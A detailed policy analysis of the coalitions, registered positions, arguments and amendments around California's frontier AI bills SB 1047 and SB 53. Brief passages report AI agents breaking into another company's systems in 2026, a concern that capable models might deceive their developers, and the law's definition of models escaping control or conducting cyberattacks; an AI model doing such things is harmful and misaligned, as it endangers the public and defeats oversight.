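AI safety groups want governments to know what frontier developers are building and to act before a disaster. In *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, the Center for AI Safety wrote that governments need developers to disclose their systems' capabilities and report serious incidents "before they escalate into catastrophic outcomes". It also called SB 53 a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047, so it evidently treats disclosure as a first step.

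The Secure AI Project works mainly on state bills that would make the largest developers write and follow safety plans. The Future of Life Institute goes much further and wants to stop companies from building AI that is generally more capable than people. Encode works on the widest range of issues of the four groups. It also campaigns on harms to young people and has joined unions in asking Congress for worker protections.

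A few rich donors pay for much of this work. The Future of Life Institute received its largest gift in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, in tokens then worth about $665 million. The Center for AI Safety has received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Anthropic has also become a major donor, with $40 million for Public First Action, a non-profit that supports AI safeguards, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026).

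Opponents can therefore portray the movement as a project of billionaires and one AI company, much as unions portray the other side. The objection is strongest against Anthropic, which could gain if regulation burdened its competitors more than itself. But Anthropic also has to obey any frontier AI law it supports, and a donor's interest does not determine whether a rule is good.

### Child-safety, civil-rights and consumer groups

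Groups that rarely discuss catastrophic risk can enter the frontier AI debate through several other issues. ParentsTogether Action, a parents' organisation, urged Newsom to sign SB 1047. In its letter, Arreaza (2024) praised the bill's whistleblower protections and investment in public computing infrastructure, and compared waiting for Congress to act on AI to waiting for it to act on privacy and gun safety. The group has lobbied Congress on those subjects for years, so state action on AI is a familiar strategy.

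Civil-rights groups mainly want to stop discrimination by automated systems, and consumer groups want companies to pay for the harm their products do. Groups of both kinds signed a 2026 letter from 40 organisations, published as the Economic Policy Institute's *Forty organizations call on Congress to center workers in federal AI legislation*. The institute, a think tank partly funded by unions, led the letter with the AFL-CIO's technology institute and two other groups. Signatories included SEIU, the AFT, the Writers Guild of America West, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the Consumer Federation of America and Public Citizen. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation also signed.

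The 40 organisations asked Congress for "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning minimum national protections that states could exceed. They cited discrimination, privacy, surveillance and job security but did not mention catastrophic harm, so Encode was supporting its partners' priorities rather than its own. The Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute, the Secure AI Project, the Teamsters and the nurses did not sign, although they may simply not have been asked.

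### Conservatives and churches

Conservative critics of AI include populists such as Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and more conventional Republicans such as Governor Spencer Cox of Utah. They worry about families, children, local communities and the power of a small elite. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* reports that their proposals tend to restrict children's access to chatbots or the construction of data centers, and that the critics are vaguest about jobs, an awkward subject for Republicans.

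Besides opposing preemption, the Institute for Family Studies wants AI companies to be liable when their products harm children. In its 2026 survey, about 80 percent of respondents supported such liability, and 76 percent wanted employers to report layoffs caused by AI, a policy unions could also support. Toscano and Stone wrote that regulation might benefit Republicans politically, but Republicans were also the people they were trying to persuade.

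It is unclear how much influence these critics have over President Trump. A conservative group called Humans First says it represents the MAGA base, but a source familiar with the administration told Axios that nobody in the group had "any access, visibility, or influence in the White House" (*AI scrambles the political map*, 2026). An administration that wants to keep AI companies friendly has reason to play down such a group, and Humans First has just as much reason to exaggerate its own importance.

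Religious leaders have supported the concerns of both labour and AI safety groups. The media justice ministry of the United Church of Christ and the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility signed the 40-organisation letter. The evangelical leaders Samuel Rodriguez and Johnnie Moore wrote to President Trump in May 2025, welcoming AI that could cure diseases and warning against autonomous machines that nobody could control. In its resolution, the AFT cited Pope Leo XIV as one of the spiritual leaders worried about what technology does to children.

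Toscano and Stone tested the Pope's words on voters without naming him. Sixty percent agreed that builders of AI must "cultivate moral discernment", the highest share for any of the survey's five statements. Only 32 percent agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation. The comparison is weak evidence about religious authority, because respondents didn't know who was speaking and a call for moral discernment is much easier to accept than a claim that AI may be civilisation's best creation.

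### Open letters that cross party lines

The broadest coalition formed around the shortest text, a statement the Future of Life Institute published on 22 October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

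The Statement on Superintelligence drew an unusual political mix of signatories, including President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, President Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed, as did Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Prince Harry and Meghan.

Signing the statement committed them to very little in law. It named no agency, penalty, date or compute threshold, and it endorsed no bill. It did not say who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or how anyone would measure public buy-in. A ban would be far stricter than either of California's frontier AI bills, since even SB 1047 would have let companies keep building more capable models if they managed the risks. One signatory could consistently reject SB 53 as too weak, and another could sign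 to express alarm and then oppose every actual proposal as badly written. The statement shows that people in both parties fear superintelligence, but not how many signatories would support a particular law.

A month earlier, according to the Center for AI Safety, former heads of state, Nobel laureates and other prominent people had asked for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" for AI. Governments around the world would still have had to choose most of the lines and decide how to enforce them. The 40 organisations that wrote to Congress in 2026 made a more usable request, because a legislator can check whether a bill sets a floor or a ceiling. But no prominent conservative group signed their letter. The letters with the most politically varied signatories asked for the least specific legislation.

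### Present harms or future catastrophes

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking AI labs to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other critics of large language models replied that the letter focused on imaginary dangers and ignored real ones, including worker exploitation, the taking of creative work and the concentration of power. The two sides have argued ever since about which harms should take priority.

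People who stress present harms argue that biased hiring software and workplace surveillance already injure identifiable people, while extinction is speculation. They also say that warnings about the distant future draw limited attention away from current victims. And they suspect that talk of godlike machines helps AI companies by making their products seem more powerful than they are. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, on Schneier on Security, compares the people who stress catastrophe to rich futurists who neglect climate change because they are thinking about colonies on Mars.

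Those who stress catastrophe reply that rules have to come first because some harms would be too large to correct afterwards. Compensation can help a worker whom an algorithm wrongly fired, but it would be inadequate for the victims of an engineered pandemic. They also point out that technology companies lobbied hard against SB 1047, which is hard to explain if warnings of disaster were mainly advertising. This argument is weaker for Anthropic, which warns of catastrophe, sells AI and funds groups that want it regulated.

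The objection that catastrophic AI risks are speculative is weaker than it was in 2023. AI agents broke into another company's systems in the summer of 2026, so loss of control is now partly a present harm. But those incidents killed no one, and they do not by themselves establish the risk of a mass-casualty attack.

The claim about attention is easier to test. Hoes and Gilardi found little sign of this effect in individuals, and California's lawmaking shows little sign of it either. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 and two weeks later vetoed a bill against "robo bosses", objecting to the breadth of its notice requirements. A year later he signed another, SB 947. If the frontier law displaced workplace rules, it did so for only a year, and Newsom's stated objection was unrelated to SB 53. The two kinds of law bind different companies and need different officials to enforce them, so passing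 one does not make the other unnecessary.

Many organisations no longer choose between campaigning on AI's present harms and on its catastrophic risks. SAG-AFTRA, for example, campaigned for digital-replica laws and SB 1047 in the same year. The dispute over which concern matters more is strongest among researchers and writers, who compete over how to describe AI. Lobbyists need votes, and they can support a partner's bill without accepting the partner's philosophy.

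### Do six factions describe these groups?

The Higher Ground Institute sorts AI politics into six factions in Gage's guide, updated just after the November 2026 elections. The Tech Right expects abundance from AI and wants one federal law to override the states. The AI Safety faction wants binding rules for frontier labs, to prevent a catastrophe. AI Populists think the problem is who controls AI rather than the technology itself. The other three are AI Ethics, MAGA Populists and Pragmatists, who shape the text of bills.

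The map explains the AI safety groups and investors such as Andreessen Horowitz fairly well, but it fits unions badly. Gage links the AFT to the AI Populists because the union supports one of their political committees, but the AFT also works with three AI companies to train teachers. The building trades unions are partners with OpenAI, whose president helps fund the Tech Right's committees, yet they belong to the AFL-CIO, which accuses "Big Tech billionaires" of endangering workers. The AFL-CIO also calls many AI products "fundamentally flawed", so it objects to the technology as well as to its owners.

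Some labels are misleading too. The Tech Right has a committee for supporting Democrats, and much of its money comes from OpenAI's president rather than from a conservative movement. Libertarians who oppose surveillance have no faction of their own, although Axios reports that the progressive leader Greg Casar wants to work with them in the House. Encode's signature on the workers' letter links AI Safety to AI Ethics, and Bannon's signature on the superintelligence statement links AI Safety to the MAGA Populists. Because one organisation can have several reasons for wanting or resisting regulation, the factions work better as a list of those reasons than as a list of separate groups.

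The institute is the non-profit sister of Higher Ground Labs, which funds campaign technology for Democrats and progressive groups, so its readers want to know which allies are available and what their money can buy. That may be why the guide gives so much space to who spent what and whether they won. Schneier's essay, which criticizes people seeking power through AI, describes three factions, divided by whether they worry about distant catastrophe, present injustice, or national security and profit. It does not treat unions as a separate group.

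## Who registered for and against California's two frontier AI bills

The legislature's final list of positions on SB 1047, in 2024, has 159 opponents and 43 supporters. A list for SB 53 a year later has 9 opponents and 54 supporters. Most of the drop in opponents comes from about 135 technology companies and investors that registered against SB 1047 and did not register on SB 53, so it doesn't show that the industry changed its mind. The main trade associations opposed both bills. OpenAI, Google and Meta are on neither list.

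### How SB 1047 gained 150 opponents

When the Senate Judiciary Committee heard SB 1047 in April 2024, it listed 41 supporters and nine opponents. The opponents were all business associations. CalMatters' *SB 1047*, a web page that reproduces the bill's official analyses, shows that by 28 August the list of supporters had grown by two names and the list of opponents by 150.

About 135 of the 159 opponents were investors, such as the start-up funder Y Combinator, or technology companies, most of them young. Twelve were business associations, and most of the rest were think tanks and campaign groups that favour light regulation. San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, also registered against the bill. The supporters were mostly AI safety groups and small technology companies, and included one union, the ironworkers.

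In Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*, Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute said that venture capital firms had mobilised a network of AI companies, and that the resulting campaign did not reflect the polls. Klein's organisation supported the bill, so he had reason to play down the opposition, but the list is consistent with his account. The companies registered within a few months of one another, and few if any could have afforded to train a model the bill covered.

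The list also includes the Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce as both a supporter and an opponent, and it still did when Senate staff updated the analysis in October.

### Positions missing from the SB 1047 list

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all took public positions on SB 1047, but none of them is on the final Senate list. An earlier Assembly list had Google as opposed unless amended, Meta as having "concerns" and IBM as opposed, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. OpenAI announced its opposition in August, warning that the bill could drive businesses out of California (Fortune, 2024). Senator Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, and that the bill asked companies to carry out safety evaluations they had already promised (Senator Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to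 SB 1047*, 2024).

Several members of Congress also opposed the bill but were not on the list. From the New World's *Need to Know*, a newsletter by an opponent of the bill, names Nancy Pelosi of San Francisco, Democrats on the House Science Committee, and Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who later promoted preemption.

Some of the bill's best-known supporters are also missing from the list. Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, endorsed the bill, as did the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the leaders of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Wiener's office also cited Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's joint AI centre, as a supporter. SEIU California and ParentsTogether Action supported the bill but are not on the list either.

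During the summer, Anthropic first asked for amendments to SB 1047. After Wiener made many of them, it told Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but did not explicitly ask him to sign it. This was the most favourable statement on the bill from a leading developer other than xAI, but it does not appear in a tally of registered positions.

### The arguments over SB 1047

Business groups objected that the bill regulated the technology itself instead of its risky uses. A coalition told Assembly members in the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) that the bill was "broken at its core" and that no amount of fine-tuning could fix it. The coalition also objected that developers would be liable for failing to foresee how other people might misuse their models. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) joined other groups in later requesting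 a veto, warning that a weaker California industry would let other countries dominate AI.

Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported the bill, gave the best answer to the argument that the state should regulate uses of AI instead of its developers. A terrorist group that adapts a powerful model to make a weapon won't obey California's rules on how people may use AI, so the developer is the only party the state can realistically regulate. This answer is much weaker for ordinary harms, such as a bank's biased lending software, because the state can regulate the bank.

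Opponents also questioned whether the dangers were real. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* (2024) said the bill had more in common with *Blade Runner* than with the real world. The break-in by AI agents in 2026 has since weakened that objection.

Open-source developers had a more specific complaint. An *Open Letter* asking for a veto argued that SB 1047 would stifle open-source AI and discourage investment. Its 228 signatories included the Berkeley computer scientists Ion Stoica and Matei Zaharia. Assembly staff answered that developers would need to be able to shut down only the models they still controlled, and that the bill did not make them strictly liable for what others did. But the bill's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk would have fallen hardest on companies that published their models, because they could not take a model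 back or supervise the people who modified it.

The Chamber of Progress also argued that SB 1047 would entrench the largest developers. Supporters pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that big companies wanted it for their own benefit. A law that large companies oppose can still hurt their smaller rivals more, but the bill's $100 million threshold made that unlikely.

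### Who registered on SB 53

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 56 entries in support of SB 53 on 11 September 2025. Encode appears three times, as Encode, Encode AI Corporation and Encode Justice, so the entries represent 54 organisations. Five associations opposed the bill, and another four opposed it unless amended.

| Kind of organisation | For | Against, or against unless amended | Examples |
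|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 1 | 0 | Anthropic |
| Trade and business associations | 0 | 9 | California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet |
| Unions | 3 | 0 | California Federation of Labor Unions, SEIU California |
| AI safety groups | 16 | 0 | Future of Life Institute, Secure AI Project, Encode |
| Child-safety and youth groups | 13 | 0 | Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction |
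| Privacy and technology watchdogs | 8 | 0 | Oakland Privacy, Tech Oversight California |
| Smaller companies and investors | 7 | 0 | Elicit, Scorecard |
| Others | 6 | 0 | University of California, Economic Security California Action |

Some of these groups could go in a different row, but under any reasonable sorting, all of the opponents and none of the supporters are trade associations.

The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists 48 supporters and eight opponents as of 9 September. It includes the California Democratic Party and the Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body, neither of which is on the Assembly's list from the same week. It omits the Chamber of Progress. It also omits Anthropic, which had only just endorsed the bill and appears on the Assembly's list as the only frontier developer to register.

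### Why the balance reversed

Seven of SB 53's nine opponents had also opposed SB 1047, so the trade associations' positions hardly changed, but start-ups and investors stayed away. SB 53's revenue threshold doesn't fully explain the start-ups' absence, because SB 1047 had not put duties on them either. A more likely reason is that they no longer feared losing the open models they build on, since SB 53 doesn't prohibit developers from releasing models. Their investors also had less reason to mobilise them. Lima-Strong reported that Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, criticised SB 53 but said it contained "thoughtful provisions" for start-ups.

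Only about a dozen of SB 1047's 43 registered supporters are also on the Assembly's list for SB 53. Most of the small technology companies are missing from the SB 53 list, as is the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which had co-sponsored SB 1047. Child-safety groups and unions took their place, though some of this growth reflects more complete registration. SEIU California and ParentsTogether Action had also supported SB 1047 but were not on its list.

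Encode did much of the recruiting among youth groups. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* describes a letter to the governor in which more than 20 technology and youth-safety organisations argued that children would be safer today if similar guardrails had existed when social media began. SB 53 has no provisions about children, so they supported it mainly as a precedent.

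Opposition also depended on what the bill contained. SB 53's first version only protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) reports no timely opposition to it in April. By July, after Wiener had added requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and other associations opposed it unless amended. The Chamber of Commerce's tone was still far milder than in 2024, as it thanked Wiener for recent changes and asked for more.

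### The associations' case against SB 53

The Chamber, CCIA and TechNet set out their remaining objections in a joint letter, which the Assembly committee printed in its September analysis.

The associations wanted the duties to depend on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, and cited the working group's warning against size thresholds. This is their best argument, because under SB 53 a company with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue does not have to publish a safety framework. But they overstated it by writing that the bill covered only developers with at least $500 million in revenue. Smaller frontier developers also have to report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers and publish basic facts about each model, although the bill's civil penalties apply only to large developers. Extending every duty to smaller firms would create the burden on start-ups that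 the associations had warned about in 2024.

The associations also wanted SB 53 to say that the original developer has no duties for a model that an unaffiliated company has substantially changed after its release. Most of the bill's duties concern the developer's own plans and tests, which another company's changes do not affect. The duty to report incidents is less clear because it covers incidents "pertaining to" a developer's frontier models, and lawyers could disagree about whether a modified copy counts.

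The associations' main trade-secret objection was to the summaries of risks from internal use that large developers must send to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months. They argued that hackers or foreign governments might steal the summaries. They also quoted the working group's advice to disclose specific vulnerabilities carefully, but that advice was about releasing details to the public, and these summaries are confidential. SB 53 exempts them from public records requests, limits access to staff who need them, and lets a developer propose a different reasonable schedule. These provisions don't guarantee that the state can keep the summaries safe. Without the summaries, however, officials would learn nothing about a model's dangers until its release, by which time a company may have used it internally for months.

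The associations also argued that California did not need special whistleblower rules for one industry, since existing law protects employees who report illegal acts. The working group had recommended broader protection because an AI company can do something dangerous, and break its own safety policy, without breaking any law. The associations called the bill's test, a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, inherently subjective, although earlier in the same letter they had cited federal protection for reports of "substantial and specific dangers" as evidence that existing law was adequate.

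Finally, they objected to a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error, and to a 15-day deadline that could require companies to report incidents before knowing all the facts. They asked for a "right to cure", meaning at least 60 days to fix a violation without a penalty. The fine depends on how serious the violation is, and the $1 million maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that could have to pay it. An incident report needs only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer can amend it later. A 60-day right to cure would have undermined the 15-day deadline, because a company could have reported an incident weeks late without paying a fine. A right to cure makes more sense for minor errors in published documents, and a request limited to those might have been harder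 to refuse.

### Anthropic's case for SB 53

Anthropic told the legislature that SB 53 would make existing good practice a legal duty. It already published a safety policy and detailed reports on its models, and it wrote that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar practices. Without a law, it argued, companies with increasingly powerful models might cut back on safety and disclosure to keep up with competitors. It said that requiring every large developer to disclose would keep any of them from being put at a disadvantage by doing so. Anthropic also preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's bill.

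The most serious weakness in this argument is that SB 53 lets each company write its own framework. A developer can be fined for breaking its promises but not for promising little. Companies may therefore promise less, and a careful developer could still lose ground to a careless one. The bill limits this danger by requiring large developers to publish and justify any material change to their frameworks within 30 days. Journalists, customers and legislators can then see who has weakened a promise, but the state can't order a company to restore it.

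Critics also suspect Anthropic of supporting rules that would burden its rivals more than itself. McCune said that SB 53 could squeeze out start-ups and entrench the biggest companies, but the revenue threshold makes this unlikely for now. Anthropic does gain something from a law that requires what it already does, because compliance costs it little. Anthropic says the same is true of its largest competitors.

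### OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz

OpenAI did not register a position on SB 53, but in August 2025 it wrote to Newsom asking California to treat developers as meeting state requirements if they had signed either the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. Following one set of rules would cost developers less than following several. But the European code is voluntary, and an agreement with a federal agency need not be public, so a developer might have satisfied a transparency law by signing an unpublished agreement.

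SB 53 includes part of what OpenAI requested. It allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept federal laws, regulations or guidance in place of the state's incident-reporting rules if the federal standards are at least as strict. After Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI said it was pleased that California had created a path toward "harmonization with the federal government".

Google and Meta did not register either, while CCIA, to which both belong, opposed the bill unless amended and then asked Newsom to veto it. A company may not agree with everything its association does, but membership lets it benefit from the association's opposition without defending it in public. After Newsom signed the law, Meta called it "a positive step". KQED took this as a sign that other developers had come to support Wiener's effort, but Lima-Strong notes that neither Meta nor OpenAI openly championed the bill.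 Praising a law that has already passed requires no sacrifice from a company, so Meta's statement is much weaker evidence of support than Anthropic's letter to the legislature.

In September 2025, two Andreessen Horowitz executives argued that many state AI bills might violate the Constitution's Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts also read the clause as limiting state laws that burden that trade. Companies offer the same model throughout the country, so a California rule about how they develop it affects customers in every state.

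The Supreme Court weakened that kind of argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). It upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs even though most of the pork sold in the state comes from elsewhere, and it rejected the idea that a state law is invalid merely because it has large effects outside the state. SB 53 is probably easier to defend than the pork law, since several of the main developers are headquartered in California and the law mostly requires them to publish information. A court could still strike down a state law whose burden on interstate trade clearly exceeded its local benefits.

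### Numbers, influence and lobbying disclosures

SB 1047's registered opponents outnumbered its registered supporters by nearly four to one, yet the bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16. The opponents then needed to persuade only Governor Newsom. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the investor Ron Conway, a major Newsom donor who had helped him survive a recall campaign in 2021, may have mattered more than any registered opponent. That account is plausible, but it isn't evidence of what changed Newsom's mind, because it relies on anonymous supporters of the bill, who had just lost and were looking for an explanation.

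Registered supporters of SB 53 outnumbered the nine associations against it six to one, but legislators removed the bill's audits and reduced its maximum penalty to address opponents' concerns. In the lists, the Brandes Lab at New York University, a single research group, counts as much as the California Chamber of Commerce or the state's union federation.

California's lobbying disclosures can fill some of the gaps. Each quarter, companies that employ lobbyists must report which bills they tried to influence and how much they spent in total. They don't have to say which side they took or how much they spent on each bill. A report that lists SB 53 shows that the company lobbied on the bill, but the company may have wanted to pass it, defeat it or change a definition in it.

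Even so, the reports can reveal lobbying by companies that left the public argument to their associations. According to Pluribus News, they show that Meta and Snap lobbied on a 2024 bill to fine social media companies for harming children. The bill won unanimous votes until the Senate Appropriations Committee amended it. The amendments, which closely followed Meta's recommendations, lowered the fines and raised the legal threshold for imposing them. The bill's author, Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal, then shelved it.

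## How SB 53 was amended, passed and signed

Legislators expanded SB 53 from a small bill into a broad one in July 2025, then narrowed it in the last two weeks of their session. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The official record shows what changed at each stage but seldom who asked for each change, because much of the bargaining took place in private.

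### A bill without opponents

Senator Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025. By March it had two parts, both of which had been in SB 1047. The first protected employees of frontier developers who reported dangers. The second set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research. Neither part required a company to test a model or publish anything about one.

The bill's sponsors argued that researchers and engineers would probably be the first to notice a dangerous product, but that non-disclosure agreements could keep them quiet. The proposed CalCompute cluster appealed to universities and start-ups that can't afford enough computing power. Teri Olle, whose organisation Economic Security California Action co-sponsored the bill, later told legislators that Stanford had 300 of the specialised chips needed for large models while Microsoft had 1.8 million. The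 bill committed the state only to planning the cluster, and only if the legislature provided the money.

CalMatters shows 12 supporters and no opponents of the bill in March. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records votes of 13 to 0 in two Senate committees and 37 to 0 on the Senate floor on 28 May. All ten Republican senators voted for the bill. At the time, it covered whistleblowers and a computing plan, so the floor vote can't show how many senators supported the safety rules that Wiener added later.

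### The Working Group's advice

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a Working Group led by the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, who heads Berkeley's computing college. Li had publicly criticised SB 1047, so the bill's opponents could not easily dismiss the group as Wiener's allies. The group took public comments on a draft in March 2025 and issued its final report on 17 June.

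The report compared AI developers with the tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused lung cancer and concealed it. Developers also know more than anyone else about the dangers of their own products, so the group wanted them to disclose the risks they had found, the precautions they had taken, and how those precautions related to the risks. It wanted oversight to cover internal use as well as released models, because a capable system might learn to deceive its developer. It also suggested requiring developers to report accidents and allowing users to report them.

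The group also advised policymakers to focus on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. SB 53 follows this advice by excluding harm from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, such as a recipe that a chatbot repeats from a public chemistry textbook.

The report endorsed no particular bill. Supporters of SB 53 summarised its approach as "trust but verify". In July the bill would have made independent auditors responsible for verification. By September it relied mainly on the companies' own reports, employees willing to speak up, and the Attorney General.

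### Disclosure and audits in July

On 1 July, the Assembly Judiciary Committee approved the small version of SB 53 by 12 votes to none. On 8 July, three weeks after the Working Group's report, Wiener added most of what later became the law. The new text would have required developers above the 10^26 threshold to publish a safety plan and a report on each new model, and to report serious incidents to the Attorney General within 15 days. The amount of the fines was still blank.

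The Assembly's privacy committee, led by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, strengthened the bill on 16 July. Its staff compared companies that assess their own safety to students who grade their own exams, and proposed yearly audits by independent firms, to which Wiener agreed. Each auditor would have checked whether the developer had followed its safety plan and whether the plan was clear enough to judge compliance. Critics had warned that few qualified auditors existed. The staff replied that governments can help create a market that serves the public, and gave it more than four years to develop by starting the audits in 2030.

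Other committee amendments helped companies. One limited the bill to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue. Another divided the fines into tiers. A company that broke the law unknowingly and endangered nobody would have paid at most $10,000, and nothing for a first violation if it fixed the problem within 30 days. A company that knowingly created a serious danger would have paid up to $1 million the first time and up to $10 million after that.

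The committee also lowered the threshold for a "catastrophic" disaster from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, so companies would have to plan for smaller disasters.

### The cuts of August and September

According to the California State Assembly's *Senate Second Reading File* (2025), SB 53 went on the Appropriations Committee's suspense file on 20 August. The committee amended the bill and approved it by 11 votes to 1 on 29 August. The amended text, published on 2 September, no longer included the audits. Wiener made further large changes on the Assembly floor on 5 September, and the bill did not change again.

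| Provision | 8 July | 17 July, after the privacy committee | 5 September, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | None | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Revenue test for the main duties | None | More than $100 million | More than $500 million |
| Maximum fine | Left blank | $10 million | $1 million |
| Deaths or serious injuries in a "catastrophic" event | More than 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
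| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who can change which developers the law covers | Attorney General, by regulation | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |
| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Public | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |

The final text cut the July bill's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, but this affected only companies that knowingly created a serious danger more than once. For a first offence of that kind, the limit was $1 million in both versions. The final text also removed the lower tiers of fines and the 30-day grace period, so a company that publishes a document late could in theory pay more than under the July bill, although the fine has to reflect how serious the violation is.

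Two changes to definitions may matter more. The July version of the bill would have required developers to report any theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and any loss of control that damaged property. The final law requires a report of either only if someone dies or is injured, so SB 53 does not require a company to tell the state about a theft that has hurt no one, even if the stolen model is its most dangerous.

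The July bill protected every employee of a large developer who reported a catastrophic risk. The final law protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who notices a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers only illegal acts. The final law also dropped protection for contractors, which leaves outside testers in a similar position, although they may be the first to find a dangerous capability.

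The September rewrite also added some duties. The final law places basic duties on smaller frontier developers, while the July committee's version had placed none on those with less than $100 million in revenue. Large developers must review their safety plans every year, and the law now states explicitly that they must follow them.

### Who asked for the changes

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in September that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", but did not say which opponents had raised which concerns. At the hearing on 11 September, Wiener said he had "worked intensively with stakeholders including the administration" before making the floor amendments. Adam Billen of Encode, another co-sponsor, described the last round of amendments as a negotiation with Newsom's staff and stakeholders, according to CalMatters' *Assembly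 Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), a transcript of the hearing. Newsom's office therefore helped shape the text he later signed, but neither Wiener nor Billen linked it to a particular clause.

The reasons for the July amendments are the best documented. The privacy committee's staff argued for the audits in writing, and the committee's July analysis explained that the revenue test would spare smaller start-ups. No public document identifies who had the audits removed in August. They were probably not removed to save the state money, because the developers would have hired the auditors themselves. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, the main costs that the Appropriations Committee expected included about $2 million a year for eight staff at the state's Department of Justice and $2.5 million to plan CalCompute, and the bill kept both.

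The trade associations probably did not propose the higher revenue threshold. In public, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and CCIA had objected to judging developers by size at all, though they may have minded a high threshold less in private. At the hearing, Wiener defended the threshold as a way to avoid placing the same obligations on start-ups as on Google, Meta or OpenAI.

Other changes fit the associations' requests better. The associations worried about the disclosure of sensitive information, and the final bill made the assessments of internal use confidential. They opposed special whistleblower rules for AI companies, and Wiener narrowed those rules. They also wanted smaller penalties, but the amendments removed the grace period they had hoped to extend to 60 days. The record does not prove that the associations' requests caused any of these changes.

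The provision that most clearly matches a single company's request lets the state accept equivalent federal rules for reporting incidents. OpenAI had asked Newsom for a broader version in August. No public record shows who wanted to end the Attorney General's power to change the law's coverage, but business groups had an obvious reason to welcome its removal because they had strongly opposed the new state regulator in SB 1047.

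### What the final law requires

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident also has to involve one of three kinds of behaviour:

- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
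- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage, and lawful activity by the federal government is exempt.

A large developer must explain in its safety plan, which the law calls a "frontier AI framework", how it decides that a model has become dangerous and what it does then. It must also cover cybersecurity, outside assessments, responses to incidents and risks from internal use. The law doesn't set the level of danger at which a company must act, so a company could choose a high one and still comply.

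When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must summarise its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must give a general reason for the redactions and keep the full version for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Large developers must also let safety staff report concerns anonymously inside the company, and must send staff who do so monthly updates on any investigation.

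If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Developers must report other critical incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. That office must review every report from a developer. Members of the public can also submit reports, but the office may choose which of those to read.

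### The final votes

The hearing on 11 September was unusually calm for a bill about a major industry. The California Chamber of Commerce's representative promised to "keep it very brief", thanked Wiener and referred the committee to a letter. TechNet, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress then endorsed those comments. Anthropic's representative spoke in favour of the bill.

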